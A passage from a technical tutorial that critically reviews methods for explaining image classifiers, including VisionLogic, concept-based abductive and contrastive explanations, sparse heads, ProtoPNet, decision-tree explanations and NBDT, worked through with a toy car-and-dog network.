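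The blurring test is the weakest step for ResNet-50. On a sample of 100 images, it found a region for 116 of 129 features, but the median region covered 46 percent of the image. Randomly placed boxes of about the same size and shape also succeeded for 105 of 129, with a median of 61 percent. Boxes this large rarely isolate a part, and much of the effect seems to come from blurring a large area, wherever it is. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the blur itself may disturb a feature.

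### Do the explanations help people predict the network?

Geng and colleagues tested their explanations on 465 people. In three rounds, participants studied 5, 10 and then 15 photographs with the network's answers. After each round, they predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs, shown without explanations. While studying, one group saw no explanations, a control group saw simple heat maps, and the others saw boxes from VisionLogic, ACE or CRAFT. ACE and CRAFT are earlier methods that find concepts automatically. The utility score is a group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations.

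| Task | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For huskies and wolves, where the aim was to detect a bias in the network, VisionLogic did significantly better than all four alternatives. For otters and beavers, it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not than no explanation (p = 0.16). People without explanations already predicted about 90 percent of those answers, which left little room for improvement, and the VisionLogic group had only 18 members. For the two foxes, no groups differed significantly, and the VisionLogic group averaged slightly lower than the group without explanations.

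So VisionLogic was clearly better than no explanation in one of the three tasks. The study also tested only the boxes, so it doesn't show whether the selected features were the right ones or whether other boxes of the same size would have helped as much.

### Enough for the class but not for the score

In the toy network, the stopping rule can leave out a filter that contributes to the class score. On the car image, with wheel = window = 1 and fur = 0, the wheel adds 2 to the car score and the window adds 1. Both classes start at 0. Adding the wheel gives car 2 and dog −1, so the method stops and selects only the wheel. This explanation reproduces the class, but its car score is 2 instead of 3 because it omits the window.

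The same caution applies to ResNet-50's median of one selected feature. If all biases are equal, a single feature with a positive response always favours the class for which it has the largest weight. A median of one therefore means that, in at least half of the images, the feature that contributes most to the predicted class has its largest, or nearly its largest, weight for that class. This indicates how specialised the head's inputs are, but the other 2,047 features may still affect the score substantially.

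The stopping rule takes rival classes into account, but sorting by the contribution to one class does not, which causes a different problem when classes share parts. Suppose the toy network has a third class, truck = 2.5·wheel. On the car image, the full scores are car 3 and truck 2.5. The method adds the wheel first, which gives car 2 and truck 2.5, so it must also add the window. But the window alone would have been enough, with car 1 and truck 0, and the wheel favours "truck" over "car".

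We could instead sort by the difference between two class scores. The result would then depend on which classes we compare. For example, the wheel is strong evidence for a car rather than a dog, but weak evidence for a truck rather than a car. To explain why the network chose one class out of 1,000, we may need a different list of parts for each plausible alternative.

The method also treats every feature it has not selected as zero. In ResNet-50, zero means that the filter responded nowhere in the image, and a real photograph is unlikely to activate only one of the 2,048 filters. The arithmetic is still valid for such inputs because the head is linear, but zero may be a poor baseline. If a filter responds equally to every image, its contribution acts like part of the bias and can't explain why one image differs from another, yet it may still rank first. An absent part also contributes nothing,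 although the lack of fur may be a good reason not to answer "dog". Measuring each response relative to its average over many images would address both problems, but the explanation would be longer and less intuitive.

### Sets that guarantee or flip a prediction

A set of features that reproduces the answer on its own may fail to do so once other features return. Consider a photograph of a car with a dog leaning out, in which the wheel and window filters respond with 1 and the fur filter with 0.9. The toy network with its original two classes gives these scores:

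| Responses kept | Car score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.1 | 1.7 | Car |
| Wheel | 2 | −1 | Car |
| Wheel and fur | 1.1 | 1.7 | Dog |
| Window and fur | 0.1 | 2.7 | Dog |
| Wheel and window | 3 | −1 | Car |

VisionLogic would stop at the wheel, but adding the fur back changes the answer to "dog". The wheel and window together guarantee the answer "car" with or without the fur. Removing either the wheel or the window from the full image changes the answer.

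*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of explanation as sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction whichever of the other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them meets the same condition.

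For filters in a linear head, the guarantee is easy to check. Let d_kj = (w_cj − w_kj) · F_j be the amount by which filter j favours the predicted class c over a rival k. A set X guarantees c if, for every rival,

b_c − b_k + Σ_(j in X) d_kj + Σ_(j not in X) min(d_kj, 0) > 0

The last sum covers the worst case, in which the only other filters left are those that favour the rival class. In the example, the wheel filter adds 3 to the score for "car" relative to "dog", the window filter adds 1 and the fur filter subtracts 3.6. The wheel alone does not guarantee "car", since 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, but the wheel and window together do, since 3 + 1 − 3.6 = 0.4.

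Canizales and colleagues work with named concepts instead of filters. They get a direction for each word from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and map these directions to the network's own responses. Their lists contain 150 to 300 concepts, too many to check every combination. They assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. If that is true, one test with all the other concepts erased is enough.

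The dog in the car breaks this assumption, because restoring the fur changes the answer. Real networks break it too. The researchers took the 50 sets that applied to the most images and restored ten random concepts to each, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 percent of the checks, depending on the network and the kind of image. Many of the abductive explanations are therefore not strict guarantees. Contrastive explanations are safer, because the researchers see the prediction change when they erase the set. But the researchers shrink each set one concept at a time, so they may miss a smaller set that would also work.

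A single image can have many minimal sets. For photographs of cars that a small residual network classified correctly, one of the search algorithms found an average of 548 sets per photograph that preserved the answer and 1,602 that changed it. But ten or fewer sets usually covered all the images of a given kind. Some sets were odd, such as "boat, sausage, wreck and sea" for photographs that CLIP correctly classified as ships. The word "sausage" may come from a quirk of the classifier or from the way the method translates responses into words.

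### Heads with fewer weights

Another approach is to replace the head with one that people can read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the convolutional layers of a trained ResNet-50 and fit a new dense layer in which most weights are zero. They minimise the classification error plus a penalty on the weights β:

λ · [(1 − α)/2 · Σ β² + α · Σ |β|]

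The second sum pushes small weights to exactly zero. The parameter λ controls the strength of the penalty, and α divides the penalty between the two sums. The new head uses about 20 features per class instead of 2,048. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

Wong and colleagues tested whether the most important features summarise each head. They kept either only the ten features with the largest weights or only the rest.

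| Head | All features | Top 10 only | Without the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the ordinary head, the top ten features are neither sufficient to preserve accuracy nor indispensable, so a list of them is a poor summary. VisionLogic's finding that one feature is usually enough for ResNet-50 comes from a different test, in which the method selects features for each image separately and is given the answer it has to reproduce. Wong and colleagues select features by weight, without looking at the image, and the network must still find the right class. *CI-CBM* (2026) reports a similar spread of evidence in a network that learns new classes over time. Without a sparsity penalty, the top concepts for an example image each added little to the score, while the rest together dominated it.

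Sparse heads also make some errors easy to trace. In over 30 percent of the sparse head's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. When shown pictures of what activates these features, people recognised the pattern in the misclassified image about 70 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a random feature. The researchers could also cause errors by adding such patterns to images. For example, the network classified a photograph as "ballplayer" after they added a chain-link fence to it.

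People can also predict a sparse head's output better than a dense head's. Wong and colleagues showed people five features of an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three images the network would rate highest for that class. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time for the sparse head and 36 percent for the dense head, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Part of this gap arises because five features are about a quarter of those the sparse head uses for a class but a tiny fraction of the dense head's 2,048. This is also the practical argument for sparse heads, since 2,048 features are too many for a person to examine.

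Later heads are even sparser. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports an accuracy of 75.7 percent on ImageNet with 0.24 percent of the weights, which would be about five per class in a head with 2,048 inputs. *QPM* (2025) gives every class the same number of features, typically five at most, and allows only the weights 0 and 1. Its successor, *MonoQPM* (2026), describes how this works. The researchers first train an ordinary network with an extra goal that makes its features differ from each other. An optimisation program then selects some of the features and assigns them to classes. Finally, the researchers train the network further with the assignments fixed, so that the features adapt to their classes.

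A toy version of such a head would compute the car score as wheel + window and the dog score as fur. Fur can't lower the car score, but it can still make "car" less probable by raising the dog score. This head is about as simple as possible, but it no longer uses the original network's features. The sparse head of Wong and colleagues leaves the features unchanged, but it still explains only its own answers, not those of the head it replaced.

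Sparsity reduces accuracy in other designs too. *FaCT* (2025), which builds concepts into the network, found that accuracy rose with the number of concepts active in each image. Each class score depends on fewer concepts than are active in the image, so its explanation can be shorter than the total suggests.

### Heads that compare parts with examples

With a sparse head, people still have to work out what each feature detects. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with ProtoPNet, a network whose head compares parts of the image with prototypes, which are stored parts of training images. To classify 200 species of bird, the network uses ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total.

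Each prototype is a list of numbers as long as the list of filter responses at one position. Let d² be the squared distance between the two lists. The similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a very small constant. It is about 0.7 when d² is 1 and 4.6 when d² is 0.01. The network calculates it at every position, keeps only the highest value for each prototype, and passes these values to a dense layer without a bias. Each contribution therefore comes from one position in the image. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for a head prototype and 4.4 for a wing prototype, and the score for that species is the weighted sum of ten such values plus any small contributions from other species' prototypes.

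Training has three stages:

1. Train the filters and prototypes together, with the dense layer's weights fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Two extra terms reward images for having a part close to a prototype of their own species and far from those of other species.
2. Replace each prototype with the closest part from a training image of its species, so that people can see what it stands for.
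3. Adjust the dense layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other species' prototypes towards zero. This discourages reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

Compared with an ordinary head, ProtoPNet raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with VGG-16 and 2.9 with VGG-19, but lowered it by 0.3 to 3.5 points with four residual and similar networks. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8 percent accuracy, comparable to some of the best networks of the time, but increased the number of prototypes in each species' explanation from ten to 30.

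The final sum is as exact as in any linear head, but "similar" is harder to interpret. Here it means a short distance between lists of filter responses, which may not match how alike two parts look to a person.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 50 people per experiment. It found no significant correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoPNet's. When people saw a prediction with its explanation, they believed 73 percent of the correct predictions but also 54 percent of the wrong ones. In another test, people saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to choose the right one. They chose correctly for 54.5 percent of the images that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, against 25 percent by chance. The explanations carry some information, but they are not a reliable way to catch mistakes.

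*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate similarity inconsistently on a fine scale, and that the experiments hid the similarity values the network uses. The second objection matters because the head adds up those values, so people who see only the matching parts can't repeat its calculation. However, Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations after pilot studies, and a full explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, similarity values and weights. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to already trained networks, reported that people did better than chance at distinguishing the explanations for the network's two most likely classes.

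Kim and colleagues also asked how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. On average across the methods tested, people said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for science or education, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving. ProtoPNet's largest accuracy loss, 3.5 points, is well below both thresholds. But people answered after a test in which they had believed more than half of the wrong predictions, so they may value the explanations more than their usefulness warrants.

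## How several dense layers use parts, explained by a decision tree

A filter in a linear head has the same weight for a class on every image, but its weight can change from one image to the next in a head with several dense layers and ReLUs between them, such as VGG-16's. We can still calculate the weights exactly for any single image. Researchers have grouped images with similar weights and arranged the groups in a decision tree.

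### Weights that hold near one image

The toy network's dense head computes h = ReLU(wheel + window − 1) and car = 2h. On the car image, wheel and window are both 1, so the ReLU receives 1 and passes it on unchanged. As long as the two responses add up to more than 1, we can leave out the ReLU and write

car = 2·wheel + 2·window − 2

Now suppose a blurred photograph gives wheel = 0.5 and window = 0.2. The ReLU receives −0.3 and outputs 0, and small changes to either response leave the output at 0. Both weights and the constant are therefore 0 near this image. The same head gives the wheel response a weight of 2 on one image and 0 on the other.

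These weights are the gradient of the class score, meaning the rate at which the score changes as each response changes. If x_i are the responses that enter the head and y is the class score, then

y = Σ_i g_i · x_i + b, with g_i = ∂y/∂x_i and b = y − Σ_i g_i · x_i

The same weights and constant apply to every input that leaves each ReLU in the same state, either on (passing its input through) or off (returning 0). For a head with three dense layers, the weights are

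g = w₃ · A₂ · W₂ · A₁ · W₁

W₁ and W₂ are the weight tables of the first two layers, and w₃ holds the last layer's weights for the class. A₁ and A₂ have a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. Only A₁ and A₂ depend on the image. VGG-16 has 4,096 units in each of its two hidden layers, so 8,192 units can be on or off, in up to 2^8192 combinations, a number with about 2,500 digits. Two photographs of cars will probably never have exactly the same combined weights.

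The gradient-based contribution of a filter is its weight times its response. On the car image, the wheel and the window each contribute 2 and the constant is −2, for a score of 2. Concept relevance propagation, which has no separate constant, gave each part 1.

On this image, setting either part to zero lowers the score by 2, which matches the part's contribution only by coincidence. If wheel = 1 and window = 0.5, the score is 1 and the wheel contributes 2, but removing the wheel lowers the score by only 1, to 0, because the ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing a part entirely. A part whose contribution is 0 can also still affect the score. On the blurred photograph, neither part contributes anything, but raising the wheel from 0.5 to 1 would raise the score to 0.4.

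### One number per filter

In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) look for decision modes, which are patterns of filter weights shared by a group of images that the network classifies similarly. They build a separate tree for each object category.

A flattened dense layer has a weight for each filter at each position. To compare images more easily, the researchers reduce these to one weight and one response per filter:

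x_d = (1/s_d) · Σ_(h,w) x(h, w, d)

g_d = (s_d/L²) · Σ_(h,w) ∂y/∂x(h, w, d)

Here d is the filter, (h, w) is a position in its L×L map, and s_d is the filter's average response over all images and positions. Dividing by s_d puts filters with strong and weak responses on the same scale. The factor s_d cancels when we multiply the two numbers, so a filter's contribution is its average weight over all positions times its total response.

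Zhang and colleagues justify this step by training the filters with the filter loss, which pushes each filter to have a single peak, at one part. But a single peak doesn't make the weights equal at all positions. Suppose a map has two positions with weights of 3 and 1, and the filter responds with 4 at one of them. The true contribution is 12 if the part is at the first position and 4 if it is at the second. Averaging the weights gives 2 × 4 = 8 in both cases, so it loses any difference in how the dense layers treat a wheel at the lower left and one at the lower right.

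The researchers also scale each image's list of weights to length 1 and divide the score and the constant by the same factor. On the toy car image, the weights (2, 2) become (0.71, 0.71) and the score falls from 2 to 0.71. The modes therefore show how important the filters are relative to each other, but not how steeply the score responds to all of them together.

### Merging images into decision modes

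The algorithm starts with one leaf for each training image of the category and builds the tree upwards:

1. Attach all the leaves directly to the root. Each leaf has the weights and constant of its own image.
2. For each pair of nodes directly below the root, work out a joint set of weights for all the images they cover.
3. Merge the pair that improves the objective most in relation to the number of images it covers. The new node takes their place below the root, and they become its children.
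4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no merger improves the objective.

The joint weights come from two calculations. The first finds ḡ, the list of weights with length 1 that has the highest total cosine similarity to the images' own weights. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.) Finding ḡ amounts to averaging the images' lists and rescaling the result to length 1. For two images with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), ḡ is (0.71, 0.71).

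The algorithm then chooses which filters to keep. Let α be a list with a 1 for each filter the mode keeps and a 0 for each one it drops. The mode predicts the score of image i as

h(x_i) = Σ_d α_d · ḡ_d · x_i,d + b

and the algorithm chooses α and b to minimise

(1/n) · Σ_i (h(x_i) − y_i)² + λ · Σ_d α_d

where n is the number of images the mode covers. The second term charges a price of λ for each filter kept. Since λ is set to 10⁻⁶ · √n, the price is higher for modes that cover many images, which encourages the general modes near the root to use fewer filters.

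The objective balances how well the tree separates the category from other images against the number of modes:

log E = Σ_i [log P(x_i) − log Q(x_i)] − β · |V|

The sum covers the images of the category, and |V| is the number of nodes directly below the root. P(x_i) is

P(x_i) = exp(γ · h(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(γ · h(x_j))

where the sum in the denominator covers all the training images, including those without the object, and h is the prediction of the best mode directly below the root. Q is the same quantity for the initial tree, and γ is 1 divided by the category's average score. P is high when the tree gives images of the category higher scores than the rest. With β = 1, each merger gains one point by removing a mode, so it improves the objective unless the sum of log P falls by a full point or more.

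Like the search for links in the explanatory graph, this one is greedy and may miss a better tree.

### Reading the tree for a new image

To explain a new image, the method runs the network on it and calculates the gradient. It then starts at the root and, at each level, moves to the child whose weights have the highest cosine similarity to this gradient. This path, called a parse, runs from a general mode, which uses fewer filters and covers many images, to the weights of a single training image.

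Most decision trees split on features of the input, such as whether there is a wheel. This one sorts an image by which group of training images the network treated most similarly, and it needs the network's own gradient to do so. Zhang and Zhu say in their survey that the tree is meant to explain predictions rather than to classify. In the toy network, the tree would contain the mode car = 2·wheel + 2·window − 2, but not the condition that the two responses must sum to more than 1. The tree can show how the head weights parts in a given image, but not what would make the head weight them differently.

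Multiplying a node's weights by the image's responses gives a contribution ρ_d for each filter. To get the contributions of named parts, the researchers use a matrix A with one row per part and one column per filter. An entry is 1 if the filter belongs to the part and 0 otherwise, and the part contributions are A · ρ. For example, if two head filters contribute 0.3 and 0.2 and a tail filter contributes −0.1, the head contributes 0.5 and the tail −0.1. The published charts show each part's share of the total absolute contributions, so here they would show 83 percent for the head and 17 percent for the tail, although the tail lowers the score.

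For one collection of images, the bird photographs from CUB200-2011, Zhang and colleagues filled in the matrix by hand, assigning each filter to the nearest of four landmarks: the breast, forehead, nape and tail. A filter for feet or wings therefore counts as one of these four, and the contribution of "the breast" is that of all filters that respond closer to the breast than to the other three landmarks.

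### How well a few modes describe the head

The researchers tested the method on four networks and three collections of animal photographs. For VGG-16 on the bird photographs, the tree had five modes directly below the root, 32 nodes in its fifth layer and 430 in its hundredth. A balanced binary tree with 10,000 leaves would need only about 15 layers, so this tree must be very lopsided, probably because many mergers added a single image or a small group to a large one.

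The table gives the results on bird photographs when the modes directly below the root explain each image. The score error is the average difference between the mode's prediction and the network's score, as a share of the highest score.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the modes | Score error | Fit to filter contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 96.5% | 91.5% | 0.075 | 0.21 |
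| VGG-M | 96.0% | 97.2% | 0.036 | 0.44 |
| VGG-S | 95.8% | 95.4% | 0.045 | 0.40 |
| AlexNet | 95.4% | 94.9% | 0.044 | 0.47 |

Both accuracy columns compare answers with the true labels, so they put bounds on fidelity but don't measure it directly. Because there are only two possible answers, VGG-16 and its modes must disagree on between 5 and 12 percent of images. The modes' higher accuracy for VGG-M doesn't make them better explanations, since it means they sometimes give a different answer from the network.

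The fit compares each filter's contribution according to the mode with its contribution according to the gradient of the image itself. For each filter, the researchers divide the smaller contribution by the larger, and count 0 if the signs differ. If the mode gives 0.2 and the gradient gives 0.4, the fit for that filter is 0.5. The average for VGG-16 is only 0.21, so five modes give the wrong size or sign for most filters' contributions, even though they usually give the right class. Part of the reason may be that any filter a mode drops counts as 0, however little it contributed.

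Going further down the tree improves the fit, but not the accuracy. These are the figures for VGG-16 on birds:

| Nodes used | Accuracy | Score error | Fit to filter contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly below the root | 91.5% | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| 10th layer | 88.3% | 0.101 | 0.28 |
| 100th layer | 88.9% | 0.083 | 0.37 |
| Leaves | 85.3% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The leaves fit perfectly by construction, because each leaf's weights are the gradient the researchers compare them with, and its constant makes up any difference in the score. The leaves also have the lowest accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method is designed to find what images of the category have in common and ignores other images. A photograph without a bird must still be matched to a mode learned from birds, and a mode that fits one bird very closely may give that photograph far too high a score.

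Even a perfect fit would not show that the contributions predict what happens when a filter is removed. The reference is a gradient-based contribution, so it has the same weakness as in the toy network, where a wheel contributed 2 but removing it lowered the score by only 1. The reference also uses weights averaged over positions, so the fit can't reveal errors from that averaging.

### Checking part contributions by ablation

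Zhang and colleagues ran a more independent check for VGG-16 on birds. They set all the filters assigned to a part to zero and compared the resulting change in the score with the part's estimated contribution. They report the difference between the two as a share of the average score.

| Nodes used | Breast | Forehead | Nape | Tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly below the root | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
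| 10th layer | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 100th layer | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The low average error, 1.3 percent of the score, is the best evidence that the tree captures something about how the dense layers use parts. But the errors are hard to interpret without the size of the true contributions, which the researchers don't report. An error of 0.005 for the tail is small if the tail contributes 0.1, but not if it contributes 0.006. In an example from the paper, a single head filter accounts for 2.32 percent of the total contribution and a feet filter for 0.72 percent, so small contributions are common.

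The error formula also averages signed differences. If a part's true contribution is 0.1 on two images and the tree estimates 0.3 and −0.1, the errors of 0.2 and −0.2 average to 0. All the published values are positive, so the researchers may have used absolute differences without saying so, or the tree may consistently overestimate. Adding up many filters also hides some errors, which may explain why the part contributions look so accurate when the fit for individual filters is only 0.21.

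Zhang and colleagues also don't report results for a single mode that covers all the images, or for groups of images chosen at random, so we can't tell how much the tree gains from having found five modes.

### The network behind the tree

The tree explains a modified VGG-16. The researchers changed its last convolutional layer, added another after it, and trained both with the filter loss. They kept the earlier convolutional layers from a network trained on 1,000 classes but trained the dense layers from scratch. The modified network had to distinguish one category from random images, and for the bird photographs it treated all 200 species as a single category.

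Each of these changes makes the head easier to explain. Filters that respond to one part make the contributions easier to name, and a head that only has to detect birds may need fewer modes than one that has to separate 1,000 classes, including dozens of similar birds. We can therefore infer little about the dense layers in Simonyan and Zisserman's original network from the number of modes found here. The method also can't be used as it stands on ResNet-50, because the filter loss doesn't suit residual networks, but it is less needed there because ResNet-50 has a linear head.

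Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation for two reasons. First, the filter loss uses no part labels, so it only roughly ties each filter to a part, and a filter may respond wrongly on a few difficult images. Second, the modes leave out minor filters to keep the explanation short. The averages over positions and images are also approximations, and given the low fit for VGG-16, they may matter more than these two reasons.

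### Grouping contributions instead of weights

A later method finds similar groups in ordinary networks. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, calculate how much each filter contributes to the class score of each training image, usually with the method behind concept relevance propagation. They then describe the images of a class as a mixture of Gaussian clusters:

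p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i · N(ν | μ_i, Σ_i)

where ν is an image's list of contributions, λ_i is the weight of cluster i, and μ_i and Σ_i are its centre and spread. Each centre is a prototype, which here means a typical prediction rather than a part of an image as in ProtoPNet. A new image belongs to the prototype under which its contributions are most probable, and subtracting the prototype from its contributions shows which filters the network used more or less than usual. For one photograph of a flamingo, a filter for water contributed more than usual and a filter for red contributed less.

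These prototypes resemble decision modes, but they group images by contribution, and a contribution is a weight times a response. Two images can therefore fall into different clusters because the head weighs the parts differently or because the images show different parts. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has a linear head, so it would have only one decision mode, but a flamingo in water and one on grass could still have different prototypes.

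Dreyer and colleagues compared several methods of calculating the contributions. To test a method, they set the filters most important for the nearest prototype to zero, one after another, and measured how much the class score fell. They also measured how often images from eight related classes, such as kinds of cat, were matched to the right prototype. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

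| Values for each filter | Effect of removal, VGG-16 | Right prototype, VGG-16 | Effect of removal, ResNet-18 | Right prototype, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 12.2 | 56.4% | 14.2 | 66.5% |
| Gradient times response | 12.2 | 56.2% | 14.2 | 66.3% |
| Average response alone | 11.1 | 24.8% | 13.1 | 41.6% |

Contributions are much better than responses for telling similar classes apart, but only slightly better for finding the filters whose removal lowers the score. Gradient times response, the quantity in the decision tree, does as well as relevance propagation on these two networks but did clearly worse on a third, EfficientNet-B0. Using more prototypes per class describes the images in more detail but did not significantly improve results on the removal test.

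Prototypes can help find irrelevant features that a network relies on. For the class "carton", the most important filter in the prototype responded to a grey watermark that covered many of the images. One cluster showed cartons with cats inside, and features of cats raised the score for "carton". The method needs enough images per class because its estimates of each cluster's spread become unstable with few images.

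Other researchers have since used the same idea. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) plots the images of a class so that those with similar concept importance lie close together, and treats each region of the plot as a strategy. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the clusters to networks that outline or locate objects, and flags predictions far from every prototype.

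### Trees that copy the network exactly

Instead of grouping similar weights, a tree can have a separate leaf for each combination of ReLU states. For the toy network's dense head, it needs only one question:

- Is wheel + window greater than 1?
- If yes, car = 2·wheel + 2·window − 2.
- If no, car = 0.

This tree gives the right score for every input, and it includes the condition that is missing from the tree of decision modes. It also correctly predicts the effect of an ablation if we set the wheel to zero and go through the tree again from the top. The result may differ from what we would predict using the contributions in the original leaf.

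*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that any ReLU network, including convolutional and residual ones, can be written as a decision tree. Each question is whether one unit is on, given the answers so far, and each leaf holds a linear formula. In one example, a network with four hidden units learned to approximate y = x². Its tree had 16 leaves, but many were impossible to reach, such as those that required x to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing them left five. The boundaries between these five were at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, which are not symmetrical around zero, so the network had not learned that the curve is.

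The number of leaves makes this impractical for larger networks. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 filters can produce 2^64 branches. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, exploit this growth by using a network with M units to represent a tree with 2^M leaves that would be too large to store.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, reduce the tree's size by building only the branches that the available data reach. On those data, the tree matches the network up to rounding errors. If a new input switches the units on and off in a new combination, the tree has no branch for it, and adding one requires the original network. From tests with small tables of data, such as measurements of iris flowers, the researchers estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need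 between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory.

The head of VGG-16 has fewer hidden units than that, but it would need far more memory because it has 25,088 inputs. For each pattern of ReLU states, the method stores the combined weights from the inputs to the next layer. For the head's second layer, that means 4,096 × 25,088 numbers, or about 0.4 gigabytes. If 1,000 images all have different patterns, the weights for this layer alone would take about 400 gigabytes. The tree would also have about one leaf per image, which is the starting point of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm. Monke and colleagues work out the mathematics for convolutional networks, but their program handles only dense ones.

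They also acknowledge that their trees are too complex to read, because each question involves a weighted sum of all the inputs. To simplify them, they report each input's weight in the leaf and its weight times its value, which is the same gradient-based contribution as before. They call these values ground truth and find that popular methods, such as LIME and SHAP, give very different values. Some of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. For a network that computes |x|, SHAP agreed with the leaf weights once the researchers corrected for a constant of 0.5. The contributions are exact for the formula in the leaf, but the toy network shows that they are not necessarily the exact effect of removing an input.

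### Trees that replace the head

Another option is to use a tree for the decision. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree with the help of a neural network and found that it generalised better than a tree trained on the data alone. Such a tree imitates the network's answers but may reach them differently.

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) keeps the network's filters and turns its final dense layer into a tree of classes. It starts with the list of filter weights for each class, pairs the most similar lists, and repeats this until all classes are joined. Each group's weights are the average of its classes' weights. At each branch, the network scores the options with these weights and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path.

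Suppose the linear toy head computes the class scores car = 2·wheel + window − fur, truck = 2.5·wheel and dog = −wheel + 3·fur. Car and truck have the most similar weights, so they form a group with their average weights, vehicle = 2.25·wheel + 0.5·window − 0.5·fur. On the car image, vehicle scores 2.75 and dog scores −1, which gives a 98 percent probability of a vehicle. Within that group, car scores 3 and truck scores 2.5, which gives 62 percent for car. The overall probability of car is 0.98 × 0.62, or about 61 percent, close to the 62 percent from an ordinary softmax over the three classes.

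The two can differ considerably on larger problems. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on three datasets of small images, with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

| Images | Original head | Tree without extra training | Tree after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

The extra training rewards the network for taking the right path through the tree. Afterwards the tree is about as accurate as the original head, even though it makes its decisions in steps. Without this training, the tree loses much of its accuracy when there are many classes, so in those cases it describes the original head poorly and explains only a network trained to use it.

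Wan and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations to find mistakes. People had to say which of three images the network had misclassified. When shown all the tree's decisions except the last, they were right in 237 of 600 cases, compared with 87 of 600 when shown heat maps and class probabilities. Guessing would give 200, so the tree was only a little better than chance, though the researchers emphasise that its score was nearly three times the other. The tree was at a disadvantage because people didn't see its last decision, where about 37 percent of its errors occur. In another test, with very blurred images, people followed the tree's answer 52 percent of the time, which Wan and colleagues count as greater trust, but the answer was right in only 30 percent of cases, so much of that trust was misplaced.

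The tree also gives little information about parts. Its branches separate groups of classes, such as animals and vehicles, and each branch still depends on a weighted sum of all the filters. The tree replaces only one dense layer, so it doesn't show how several dense layers combine parts such as a wheel and a window.

*ConceptTree* (2026) uses questions that are easier to read. A trained layer converts 512 features from a fixed ResNet-18 into concepts, and a single decision tree uses these to choose a robot's next skill. Each question compares one concept with a threshold. Training the concepts and the tree takes less than two minutes per task. A person can follow the tree's decision step by step, but the layer that converts filter outputs into concepts is learned and still needs its own explanation.

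## Logical rules that relate filters to classes

A logical rule for the toy network might be "if the wheel filter is active and the fur filter is not, the answer is car". Each filter is either active or inactive, which makes the rule easier to read than a weighted sum. It is also easier to apply to a new image than the tree of decision modes, which needs the network's gradient. Unlike a graph of parts that occur together, rules can require a part to be absent and can include exceptions.

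### From a feature map to true or false

Researchers turn a filter into a true-or-false statement by reducing its feature map to one number, called a norm, and comparing this with a threshold. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values in the map, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A 2×2 map with a single response of 4 and zeros elsewhere has an L1 norm and an L2 norm of 4. A map with a response of 1 at all four positions also has an L1 norm of 4, but its L2 norm is 2. The L1 norm can therefore be the same for one clear wheel as for a faint response all over the image. Both norms discard the position of the response.

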